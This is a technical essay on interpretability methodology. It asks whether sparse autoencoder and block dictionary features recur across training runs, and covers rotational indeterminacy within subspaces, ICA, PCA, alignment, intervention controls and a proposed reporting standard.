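The use of explained variance as the score is a bigger problem. McCann also fed an SAE random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations it was trained on. In a small transformer trained on matching brackets, the SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance of this noise, compared with 98% to 99% for the rotated activations of another seed. The noise contains no features, so most of the recovery could come from lining up the directions in which the two networks' activations vary most. A useful control would shuffle the tokens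 of one network before fitting the rotation. If the explained variance stayed high, it would not be evidence of shared features.

The correlations between activations are better evidence. Matching the covariance alone would not make a latent fire on the same tokens in two networks, so their rise from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 probably reflects features that the networks share.

Other work supports the view that a rotation captures real correspondence. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted rotations between language models trained separately on different languages. After rotation, an item's nearest representation in the other model was its correct counterpart 98.1% of the time for English and French at layer 8, and 98.7% for English and Russian at layer 6. This test is stricter than explained variance because each item has to be closer to its own counterpart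 than to any other item's.

The same study found that the remaining mismatch was spread over many dimensions, mostly outside the directions in which the target model varies most. This matters for small features because the fit minimizes total squared error, so a feature that accounts for 0.1% of the variance barely affects it. The rotation could misalign the weekday plane without visibly changing the overall score.

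A separate test is therefore better for a claim about one feature. One could fit the rotation on text that contains no names of days, then measure the overlap between the two weekday planes. A high overlap would be strong evidence of agreement, since the rotation was fitted without that feature, but a low overlap would be ambiguous, because text without weekdays may not determine how the rotation should map that plane.

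Steering tests a vector's function by adding it to the activations to push the model's output in some direction, such as towards positive sentiment. McCann took three steering vectors from one Pythia network and added them to the others without rotating them. They disturbed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original network, which shows that unaligned vectors are unsafe to reuse. McCann predicts that the vectors would transfer better after rotation but did not test this in the Pythia experiments.

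### What a second network adds

An accidental quirk of one network, such as the particular direction of its massive activations, would appear in every dictionary trained on it, so agreement between dictionary seeds cannot rule out that explanation for a feature. A retrained network should have different quirks, so a feature that appears in both networks is more likely to come from the data, the task or the architecture.

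But two Pythia seeds still share all of these, so a latent for a common word could recur simply because the word is common. Lan and colleagues checked for this by comparing SAEs from a trained Pythia-70m with SAEs from one with random weights. They found very little similarity, and only about 1% of pairs passed their filters. However, only 2% to 4% of pairs passed between SAEs from trained networks, so the contrast is smaller than the 1% alone suggests. Agreement also doesn't show that either network uses the feature. Showing that requires intervening in each network.

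One can find out how much of the disagreement between networks comes from dictionary training by training at least two dictionaries on each network and comparing the scores within networks with the scores between them. Suppose the average overlap of matched blocks is 0.50 for two dictionaries on the same network and, after alignment, 0.45 for dictionaries on different networks. Then nearly all of the disagreement comes from dictionary training. If the second figure were 0.10, the networks themselves would probably differ, or the alignment would have failed for those features.

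For features with several dimensions, the evidence is mostly a few examples. The circles that Engels and colleagues found for weekdays and months recur in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which differ far more than two seeds of one model do. But researchers knew to look for these features, and their circular shape is obvious from the calendar. A systematic test would train block dictionaries on several seeds of one network and match the blocks by their codes. The nine public Pythia networks would be enough to start.

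## What rotation inside a subspace leaves undetermined

Suppose the weekday blocks from two runs span the same plane, fire on the same tokens and have canonical correlations of 1. The first coordinate of the code may still separate weekdays from the weekend in one run, and Monday from Thursday and Friday in the other. Both results are equally valid because the training loss of a block dictionary is the same for every choice of axes inside a block.

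### Why the loss leaves the axes open

Let $Q$ be any $r \times r$ rotation or reflection. Since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity, block $g$'s contribution satisfies

$$D_g z_g = (D_g Q^\top)(Q z_g).$$

The rotation changes the decoder's axes and the code's coordinates, but their product is the same vector. The encoder can produce the new code directly if its rows and offset for that block are also multiplied by $Q$. The code's norm stays the same because $\lVert Q z_g \rVert^2 = z_g^\top Q^\top Q z_g = \lVert z_g \rVert^2$. The block therefore keeps its rank among the other blocks, and the dictionary selects it on the same tokens. In the Group Lasso version, the shrinkage and the penalty depend only on the norm, so they don't change either.

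Each block can have its own rotation $Q$. A rotation in $r$ dimensions has $r(r-1)/2$ free angles, so a SASA dictionary with 4,096 blocks of width 6 has 61,440 free angles, and the random seed determines their values.

If only reconstruction mattered, there would be even more freedom. With a separate encoder and decoder, any invertible matrix $A$ gives $D_g z_g = (D_g A^{-1})(A z_g)$. Let $A$ double the first coordinate and halve the second. The codes $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which both have norm 1, become $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$. The block now beats a competitor of norm 1.5 on the first input and loses to one of norm 0.75 on the second. Only maps that preserve every length avoid such changes, and these are the rotations and reflections. (Multiplying the codes of all blocks by one common factor is also harmless.)

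In Dalili and Mahdavi's SASA, this narrowing comes only from the selection step, because the penalty acts on the product of decoder and encoder, which no invertible map changes. On real data, a slight stretch may not change which blocks are selected, so two SASA or Vanilla blocks can differ by somewhat more than a rotation. Grassmannian blocks can't differ by more than a rotation because their decoder directions must stay orthonormal.

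Linear autoencoders, which have no sparsity, show the same narrowing for a different reason. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) proves that an L2 penalty on the encoder and decoder weights narrows the possible transformations from all invertible maps to rotations and reflections. For the stretch above, the squared entries of $A$ and $A^{-1}$ add up to 8.5, compared with 4 for a rotation and its inverse. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) penalises each latent by a different amount, which leaves only reflections at the best solutions. Unequal penalties might also work inside a block, but the resulting axes would be principal components, which have their own problems.

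The identity applies to one block at a time. If a run splits a feature across two blocks, as Jerpelea and Ananthram often saw, a rotation that mixes the blocks changes both norms and can change when each block fires. But if both blocks always fire together, the rotated blocks reconstruct the feature just as well, so the freedom to rotate extends to their joint subspace.

### What two rotated codes still share

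The table compares rotating or reflecting a block's code with applying a general invertible map to it, assuming the decoder compensates in both cases.

| Property | After a rotation or reflection | After any invertible map |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace, and contribution to the activation | Same | Same |
| What a linear probe can read from the whole code | Same | Same |
| Topology, such as a closed loop or an open curve | Same | Same |
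| Cyclic order around the origin | Same, but the direction may reverse | Same, but the direction may reverse |
| Norm of the code | Same | Changes |
| Distances and angles between codes | Same | Change |
| A single axis, its sign and its label | Change | Change |

Within a single network, the vector that a block adds for "Monday" is well defined but its coordinates are arbitrary, so a claim about "coordinate 1 of block 37" has no meaning outside its own run.

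Evaluations that score coordinates one at a time can give different results for equivalent blocks. A linear probe on the whole code can adapt to a rotation by changing its weights from $a$ to $Qa$, as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows, but a probe restricted to one coordinate cannot. If a signal lies entirely in the first of two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, a 45-degree rotation spreads it over both, and the best single coordinate then has a correlation of 0.71 with it.

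Jedryszek and Crook rotated a set of real decoder directions within its span and the overlap stayed at 1.00, confirming that such a rotation does not change their subspace score. Adding noise to a copy of the set lowered the score smoothly.

### When the data can fix the axes

Statisticians met this problem in factor analysis long before neural networks. Factor analysis explains many observed variables by a few hidden Gaussian ones, and any rotation of the hidden variables explains the data equally well. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the main remedy, which is to assume that the hidden variables are not Gaussian.

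For linear models, this leads to independent component analysis (ICA). *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces it with two people speaking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, so the recordings are $x = As$, where the mixing matrix $A$ and the sources $s$ are unknown. ICA assumes the sources are statistically independent. Sums of independent variables are usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA looks for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian.

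One measure of this is kurtosis, which for a variable $y$ with mean 0 and variance 1 is $E[y^4] - 3$. It is zero for a Gaussian. Two independent sources with uniform distributions fill a square, and along either side of the square the kurtosis is −1.2. Along the diagonal it is

$$2 \times \Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big)^4 \times (-1.2) = -0.6 .$$

The sides therefore stand out, and ICA recovers them up to order, sign and scale. But two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance form a cloud whose density depends only on distance from the centre. Kurtosis is zero in every direction, and no other measure could find the axes either. ICA can therefore work with at most one Gaussian source.

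*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) shows that when a model fixes the distribution of its hidden variables, those variables are undetermined up to exactly the maps that leave this distribution unchanged. For a round Gaussian, these maps include every rotation. The same is true of points spread evenly around a circle, which are not Gaussian.

ICA does not help with a circle, or with any other feature that is irreducible in the sense of Engels and colleagues, because no rotation makes the coordinates independent. If ICA finds a rotation that makes a block's coordinates independent, the block holds several smaller features and should be split.

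This definition of irreducibility allows only rotations and shifts, so it can count a block as irreducible even when the block consists of two independent features. For example, two independent, uniformly distributed features whose directions meet at 60 degrees fill a parallelogram. No rotation makes its coordinates independent, but ICA would recover both directions. Features in superposition are often not orthogonal, so it is worth running ICA on a block before calling it irreducible.

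#### Independent subspaces

Independent subspace analysis replaces independent variables with independent groups of variables. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, projected images onto several subspaces and made the norms of the projections as independent as possible. The norms became features that are insensitive to a pattern's phase and to small shifts, much like complex cells in the visual cortex. Block dictionaries also use the norm for selection.

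Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, proves how much such a method can recover. He calls a random vector irreducible if it contains no smaller independent part. Any random vector with finite covariance then splits into irreducible parts, and the split is unique except for three freedoms:

- One can reorder parts of the same dimension.
- One can apply any invertible map within a part.
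- All the Gaussian directions form a single part, with no preferred axes inside it.

The theorem identifies the subspaces and their dimensions, but not the axes within them. *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance* notes that whitening the data first reduces the freedom within each subspace from invertible maps to rotations and reflections.

Theis also applied ordinary ICA to data containing a two-dimensional irreducible part and a one-dimensional one. Across 100 runs, none of three ICA algorithms recovered the original mixing matrix, but two of them, JADE and Extended Infomax, found the correct subspaces. Comparing single directions would have shown only failures. Gerasimov and colleagues propose the same pattern for SAEs and illustrate it with their synthetic plane.

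#### Non-negative and sparse codes

Requiring non-negative codes can fix the axes without measuring non-Gaussianity. *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* (2017) sets out the theorem, due to Mark Plumbley, which assumes independent, non-negative sources that come arbitrarily close to zero. One first whitens the data without subtracting the mean, because subtracting it would destroy the non-negativity, and then looks for a rotation that makes every value non-negative. Any such rotation recovers the sources up to their order. This works because the data fill a corner up to its edges, so turning the axes by 10 degrees moves a point at $(1, 0)$ to $(0.98, -0.17)$, making one coordinate negative. *Biologically plausible single-layer networks for nonnegative independent component analysis* (2020) emphasises the need for sources that reach near zero. If they didn't,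 the axes could turn slightly without making any value negative.

Requiring codes to be non-negative is too restrictive inside a block. With two orthonormal axes, non-negative codes cover a quarter of the plane, which contains at most two of the seven days of the week, if they are evenly spaced around a circle. Fel and colleagues leave out ReLU because it would restrict a block to a cone instead of the full subspace.

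An L1 penalty inside the block would also be lower for some axes than for others. For a mixture like the dog breeds, where each point lies on one of the axes, the penalty for a point at distance 1 is 1 with the correct axes and 1.41 after a 45-degree turn. The difference is large, but such a mixture is again reducible. For seven points evenly spaced around a circle, the average penalty varies only between 1.268 and 1.276 as the axes turn, and it reaches its minimum at 28 different rotations, so any noise in training could determine which one a run reaches.

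Sparsity elsewhere in the model is not much more help in fixing the axes within a block. The restricted-isometry theorem of Nelson and colleagues fixes only latents that sometimes fire separately, and the directions in a block always fire together. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that a sparse pattern of connections between sources and observed variables can fix the axes even for Gaussian sources. For a block, this would require decoder directions that touch only a few coordinates of the activation. The residual stream's coordinates are only slightly privileged, so there is little reason to expect such directions.

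One can always choose axes by convention. Varimax, a standard method in factor analysis, rotates the axes to give a simple pattern of weights. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) describes such methods as selecting a more interpretable representation among equivalent ones. *PathFinder* (2026), a method for factorising several linked datasets, has a loss that stays the same under rotation, and runs ICA afterwards to choose the factors. Choosing axes this way helps in interpreting a result, but these methods return axes even when the data favour none, so the axes need their own test of agreement between runs.

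### Seven days on a circle

In this example, the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and each day occurs equally often. Run A's first axis points toward Monday, and run B's points toward Wednesday.

| Day | Code in run A | Code in run B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | (0.62, −0.78) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | (1.00, 0.00) |
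| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | (−0.90, −0.43) |

Someone labelling the first coordinate from its extreme values would call it "Monday versus late in the week" in run A and "midweek versus weekend" in run B. The two coordinates have a correlation of −0.22, and the data give no reason to prefer either, even though the second label sounds like a real discovery.

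Principal component analysis cannot decide between them. The variance along a direction at angle $\varphi$ is

$$\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j=0}^{6} \cos^2\!\Big(\frac{2\pi j}{7} - \varphi\Big) = \frac{1}{2},$$

whatever $\varphi$ is. Every pair of perpendicular axes is therefore a valid set of principal components, and software returns whichever pair the rounding errors produce. Kurtosis doesn't help either, because it is −1.5 in every direction. The lowest power of the coordinates whose average depends on the direction is the seventh.

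Procrustes alignment removes the difference. It finds the rotation by 103 degrees,

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} -0.22 & -0.97 \\ 0.97 & -0.22 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z_A = R\, z_B ,$$

after which all seven codes agree exactly. Some things agreed even before the alignment. In both runs, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, days two steps apart are 1.56 apart, and days three steps apart are 1.95 apart. The label "midweek versus weekend" also carries over. It describes a direction that exists in run A too, 103 degrees from its first axis, along with infinitely many others.

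If both dictionaries come from the same network, $R$ doesn't need to be fitted. When the decoders have orthonormal columns and span the same plane, $R = D_A^\top D_B$, so one can compute $R$ from the decoders and then check it on the codes. For different networks, $R$ must be fitted to the data. Two neighbouring days are enough to determine a rotation or reflection of a plane, so the other five can be used to test the fit.

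The fit has to use the names of the days. In the table, Wednesday has the same code in run B as Monday has in run A, so matching the points by position alone would pair the wrong days. Seven rotations and seven reflections map the set of points onto itself. There are 5,040 ways to assign the names, so a random assignment has a 14 in 5,040, or 1 in 360, chance of fitting perfectly. Even a perfect match on seven days is not overwhelming evidence by itself.

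Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) used this kind of alignment in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, with shuffled month names as a control. They compared the positions their theory predicts for the twelve months with word embeddings from a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia. After one rotation or reflection per plane, the mean cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months. The same control works for comparing two training runs.

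Real cyclic features should come close to the ideal case. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that this symmetry makes word embeddings place the months along sine and cosine components that come in pairs of equal variance. The same geometry appears in large language models. But the symmetry is only approximate. Storan and colleagues found that distance alone explains 87% of the variation in how often pairs of months co-occur, and that the leading variances fall into nearly equal pairs. PCA will therefore return definite axes for the months, but small irregularities in the text will determine which ones.

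### Features with a longest axis

When a feature is elongated, the data determine its longest axis. Karkada and colleagues show that an open sequence, such as the years of history, produces components one at a time instead of in pairs, each with a different variance. PCA therefore finds the longest axis in every run, up to its sign, which can be fixed by a convention such as "later years are positive".

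How well the axes hold up depends on the gap between their variances. Suppose run A's code has variances $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$ and no correlation between its coordinates. In run B, described in the same coordinates, a small covariance $\varepsilon$ appears between them. The main axis turns by an angle $\varphi$, where

$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}.$$

An $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 turns the axis by 2 degrees when the variances are 0.8 and 0.2, but by 32 degrees when they are 0.51 and 0.49. A tiny change can also reverse the order of two nearly equal variances, so that run A's first component becomes run B's second.

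The choice of text can also rotate the axes. The first principal component of the weekday circle points at Monday if Monday occurs twice as often as the other days, and at Wednesday if Wednesday does. Averaging the contributions for each day before running PCA removes this effect, but it leaves the axes undetermined, because only the unequal frequencies fixed them.

### Reading a block through its principal components

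Fel and colleagues describe the principal components of a block's contributions as the feature's factors of variation in decreasing order of importance. Their formula for this basis requires only orthonormal axes that capture as much total variance as possible. When there are as many axes as the block has dimensions, every rotation of the basis captures all the variance. Only the ordering by variance determines the particular axes, so they are less reliable when the variances are close together.

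Fel and colleagues illustrate such blocks by colouring each image patch according to its first three principal coordinates, mapped to red, green and blue. If two of the variances are nearly equal, a second run can give the same feature quite different colours. Similarity in colour between patches is better evidence than the colours themselves, since nearby points stay nearby under any rotation.

If each of the first three planes in their curve-orientation block divides its share of the variance evenly between its two axes, the six axes hold 29.5%, 29.5%, 9%, 9%, 6% and 6%. PCA should then separate the first plane from the rest in every run, and usually the second from the third, although that gap is much smaller. Within each plane, the two axes would have equal variance, so PCA would have no basis for choosing one pair of axes over another.

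More symmetry produces larger groups of equal variances. Storan and colleagues show that the components come in groups of three, five and seven if the statistics of a set of words are the same under every rotation of a sphere, as they roughly are for the names of celestial objects. They found this grouping in the activations of five of the seven language models they examined. Such a group has a fixed meaning as a whole, but no single axis in it does.

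A component's number doesn't reliably identify what it represents across runs either. In another run, the intensity component of the weekday cluster might vary less and come third, which would move the circle from components 2 and 3 to components 1 and 2. If the variance of intensity were close to the circle's, PCA could mix the two, and no pair of components would show a clean circle. The irreducibility tests, which examine pairs of components, could then miss the feature.

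It is better to treat components with nearly equal variances as one subspace. One can then compare these subspaces between runs by their principal angles and fit a single rotation within each subspace. The variation between runs gives a reasonable standard for "nearly equal". Two components belong together if $\lambda_1 - \lambda_2$ is not several times larger than the typical $\varepsilon$.

For a known cycle, such as the days of the week, named points can set the axes instead of principal components. Putting Monday at 0 degrees and Tuesday in the positive direction fixes both the rotation and the reflection. This choice is still a convention, but the axes mean the same thing in every run that follows it.

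## What has to be shown before a feature counts as found

In the weekday example, two runs can have the same plane, the same order of days and the same distances between days, but differ in every axis. Whether they "found the same feature" depends on which of four claims that phrase refers to.

| Claim | Test | Control | Typical overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subspace recurs | Overlap and principal angles between occupied spans, over all pairs of runs | The same matching on random dictionaries with the activations' covariance | "Both runs found the same feature", although two blocks can hold different values in one plane |
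| The arrangement of values recurs | Fit one rotation or reflection on some values, then compare the others | Shuffled labels for the values | "The network calculates with this circle", although word statistics alone can produce a circle |
| A particular axis recurs | Compare the axes without fitting a rotation to the feature | Axes turned at random inside the same subspace | "Dimension 1 is weekday versus weekend", although a convention or a tiny difference in variance picked the axis |
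| The network uses the feature | Remove or alter the whole subspace and measure the output | Other subspaces of equal size and variance; tasks that should not change | "The network reads the day from this plane", although the test only removed weekdays as a category |

For dictionaries trained on one network, the first three claims are listed from weakest to strongest. The claim about use concerns the network rather than the dictionaries, and a network can use a circle that has no recurring axis.

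The control for axes matters most in small subspaces. In a shared plane, two axes chosen at random have an average absolute cosine of 0.64 and pass the usual threshold of 0.7 about half the time. If each axis is matched to the closer of the other run's two perpendicular axes, the angle between them is never more than 45 degrees, so every axis passes, with an average of 0.90. A score of 0.9 is therefore no evidence of a shared axis inside a plane, although it would be excellent for two directions in a 768-dimensional space.

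### Three positions on what a dictionary is

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). Retraining with a new seed tests only uniqueness. Much of the dispute about SAE features is over which of these properties matters.

Paulo and Belrose conclude from the low agreement between seeds that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the network truly uses. Their best argument is that many unmatched latents are interpretable, so any single run misses features a person would want on the list. They attribute the differences between seeds to the SAE loss, which is nonconvex and has many local optima. They suggest treating feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide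 the activation space into categories, which can be divided further.

One reply is that matching single directions cannot distinguish a missing feature from a rotated one. Local optima also do not fully explain why runs disagree, because two perfectly optimised runs could still tile the same circle with different latents. Such disagreement does not count against a unique subspace, but it is unclear how many of the unmatched latents it explains, because there is little evidence on small subspaces in real models.

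Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency as a standard measure of SAE quality. They argue that steering, ablation and circuit analysis all assume well-defined features, and that a circuit is hard to validate if its features change with the seed. To those who think a decomposition only needs to be useful, they reply that stable parts make it more useful. They also found that latents with similar directions tend to have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of the descriptions of matched latents from 1 to 10. The average was 8.28 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.71 for pairs below about 0.11.

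They write that consistency is "not a substitute for faithfulness", that inconsistent features can still be useful for exploration, and that a one-off applied project may do better to use its computing budget for longer training. They also warn that rare features recur less often, so relying on consistency could lead researchers to overlook features for minority groups or low-resource languages.

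The main objection to Song and colleagues' proposal is that PW-MCC requires the same directions up to sign, so it penalises two runs that find the same plane with different axes. Developers who tuned their methods for PW-MCC might favour dictionaries that impose the same arbitrary axes in every run. Song and colleagues leave subspace alignment to future work, but it seems to be the kind of consistency researchers should ask for when features have several dimensions.

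Leask and colleagues question whether SAEs find a complete set of features and whether those features are atomic. They compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 by stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstruction. One such latent responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE had therefore missed some information, not just represented it more coarsely.

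One way to test whether an SAE's latents are atomic is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on their decoder directions. In one such test, a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents rebuilt each of the first SAE's 49,152 decoder directions from about four of its own latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

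Sparsity is a plausible reason for such compounds. With three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, but describing each one takes two active latents. If the SAE instead has nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", each coloured shape activates only one. A larger SAE can therefore lower its sparsity penalty by learning combinations.

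These experiments vary the size of the dictionary and not the seed, so they provide little evidence about whether reruns agree. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, and the researchers had to choose its size too, so its parts may not be the atoms either. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and remain unsure whether canonical units exist. Still, their argument applies to subspaces as well as to latents. If every run returned the same six-dimensional block for days, months and seasons, that block might still be several features.

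The three positions are more compatible than they seem. Paulo and Belrose are right about lists of single latents from current SAEs, and Song and colleagues are right that a claim about a particular latent requires that latent to recur across training runs. Neither group measured whether small subspaces recur.

### Agreement and good descriptions without a learned feature

Reruns share a method, a network and usually the training text, and any of these can make their features agree. A plausible description of a feature does not rule this out. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of them with random weights. In one version, they redrew every weight matrix from Gaussian noise with the original mean and variance.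 Another version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, and a third used the weights from before training.

A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE. Each description's score measured how well a model could use it to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a text were the ones on which the latent fired. In many settings, trained and random networks had similar scores, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

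The latents did differ. In the trained networks, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract features, while in the random networks they kept responding to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse and that random layers preserve or even strengthen this sparsity. They claim only that a high average description score cannot show that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones.

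Agreement between seeds can't rule out every cause the runs share. A feature is less likely to be an artefact of the method or the sample if it also recurs under a different sparsity rule, in another data order and on different text. To check whether a feature comes from the text or the architecture, Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparison with random networks.

### Disagreement with nearly the same behaviour

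The opposite inference can fail too. In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues found that how much data an SAE needs depends on whether the goal is good behaviour or reproducible latents. They trained four kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M with 5, 25 or 50 million activations, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

Reconstruction was close to the reference almost from the start. For a BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and 80 active on Gemma-2-2B, replacing the activation with its reconstruction preserved 97.9% of the model's ability to predict text after training on 5 million activations, and 98.7% after 500 million. Other measures, such as how well a single latent detects a concept, fluctuated and did not consistently improve with more data.

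The latents took much longer to converge. The table shows the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule when matched with the reference.

| Model and SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
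| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Two dictionaries can therefore do nearly the same job while sharing almost no latents under this rule. A dictionary with low agreement may still represent the activations well, and good benchmark scores don't show that its latents would recur. Matched latents that were only moderately aligned could also have unrelated meanings. In one pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent was for medical topics and the other was for mathematical expressions and code.

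The choice of data mattered as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples that favour activations far from those already chosen. Training on the spread-out samples gave latents with better descriptions in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstruction. With 5 million activations on Gemma-2-2B, the activations in the spread-out samples were also about 29% longer than normal on average. So better descriptions can come from training on less typical activations.

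Several details limit what the percentages mean:

- Ghosh and colleagues compared each SAE with a single reference and report no second reference from another seed. Two full-size runs might themselves share only half their latents, so it is unclear how far 29% is from the ceiling.
- The runs probably started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper lists as examples, both latents have the same index, which would almost never happen with independent starts. Agreement between different seeds could be lower.
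- The paper describes a fixed number of training steps, but also batches of 2,048 activations that the SAE sees only once. Under the second description, 5 million activations allow about 2,400 steps and 500 million about 244,000. Some of the effect of data could then be an effect of longer training.
- For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the statistical tests of behaviour compare only four configurations, so a difference without statistical significance is weak evidence of equality.

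Ghosh and colleagues also prove that encoder and decoder directions converge as the data grow, under four conditions. One is that every best solution has the same directions up to reordering. A tiled plane violates this condition, so we can't conclude from the theorem that its axes will converge with more data. The experiments did not measure subspaces, so they don't show whether the dictionaries trained on little data had already found the right ones.

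### What an intervention on a subspace should change

Neither agreement nor good behaviour shows that the network uses a feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes two ways a decoder direction can match a known feature and still fail an intervention. The encoder may not activate the latent when the feature is present. The latent may also point the opposite way, in which case the intervention fails even though the absolute cosine similarity is high.

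For a feature with projector $P$, two interventions are natural:

$$x' = x - P(x - \mu) \quad \text{(removal)}, \qquad x' = x + P(x_s - x) \quad \text{(replacement)}.$$

Removal sets the part of the activation $x$ inside the subspace to its average, which is the same part of the mean activation $\mu$. Replacement takes that part from another prompt's activation $x_s$ and leaves the rest of $x$ unchanged. If $x$ comes from a prompt about Monday and $x_s$ from one about Thursday, the answer should change to the one for Thursday. Replacement is the stronger test, because removal can show that the network depends on the subspace without showing that it uses the values inside it. Dalili and Mahdavi's steering of weekday names doesn't show this either.

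Both formulas depend on the subspace only through $P$, which is the same for every choice of axes. If rotating the axes of a block changes the measured effect, the experiment has tested a coordinate rather than the feature.

Ablating one latent of a tiled feature has this problem. In the earlier circle example, run A's latents are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and run B's are at 60, 180 and 300. For the point at 30 degrees, the most active latent is at 0 degrees in run A and at 60 in run B. Removing it leaves a vector of length 0.58 in both runs, at 120 degrees in run A and at 300 in run B. The ablation has moved the feature a quarter turn forwards in run A and backwards in run B rather than removing it, so the two experiments would seem to contradict each other. Run A's ablation also has no effect on points between 120 and 240 degrees, where the latent is inactive. Removing the whole plane gives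 the same result in both runs.

Bhalla and colleagues similarly argue that steering along one latent moves the activation off the curved shape on which the real values lie. When they instead moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from the average position for one value to the average position for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the output probabilities changed smoothly.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives a good example of testing a whole subspace. It studies a language model that tracks the number of characters in a line so that it can break the line in time. The researchers averaged the activations for each character count, took the leading principal components of these averages and removed the subspace they span from one early layer. They compared the effect with that of removing a random subspace of the same dimension. Removing the character-count subspace had a large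 effect only when the next token was a line break. In a second experiment, they changed the model's representation of the count at the end of a 42-character line. Altering six dimensions, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, was enough to change where the model broke the line.

The researchers caution that other features may share a feature's subspace. They worry less about this for character counts, which are active on nearly every token. A weekday plane is inactive on most tokens, so other features could easily share some of its directions. A test on text without weekdays would show whether removing the plane does other damage.

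A random subspace is also a weak control by itself. In 768 dimensions, a random plane holds about 0.3% of the variance on average, so removing it will rarely have much effect. Removing another feature's plane that holds the same amount of variance is a fairer comparison.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) shows why a control is necessary. In a recurrent network that solves Sudoku and mazes, a linear classifier could read task variables from the internal state, but removing the classifier's directions had little effect on the network's behaviour. Removing the highest-ranked SAE latents did more damage, but removing randomly chosen latents did about as much. Without this comparison, the ranking would have seemed to identify the latents that matter.

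### A reporting standard

A short report on a multi-dimensional feature could follow these rules:

1. Name the claim: subspace, arrangement, axis or use.
2. State what differed between the runs, how many there were, and in how many the feature had no match.
3. Give the method that produced the subspace, the variance threshold and the dimension in each run.
4. For a subspace, report the overlap beside the baseline from random dictionaries, with an interval from resampling whole runs.
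5. For an arrangement, report how often the blocks fire together, the fit on values left out of the alignment, and the fit with shuffled labels.
6. For an axis, state the rule that picks it and the variances along and across it, and compare it with random axes in the same subspace. Otherwise, call the axes arbitrary.
7. For use, intervene with each run's version of the subspace, and include a control of equal variance.
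8. List the claims that the experiments did not test.

### An invented example

Suppose we train five block dictionaries, each from different starting weights, on the 768-dimensional activations of one layer of a network. In all five, one block fires on the names of the eight compass points, and its contributions span a plane.

| Measurement over the ten pairs of runs | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
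| Mean overlap score | 0.93 | 0.05 for random dictionaries |
| Tokens on which both blocks fire, as a share of those on which either does | 0.90 | – |
| Cyclic order of the eight names | Same in all pairs | 1 in 2,520 for random orders |
| Mean cosine for the six names left out of the alignment | 0.97 | 0.10 with shuffled names |
| Mean absolute cosine between first principal components | 0.55 | 0.64 for random axes in a plane |

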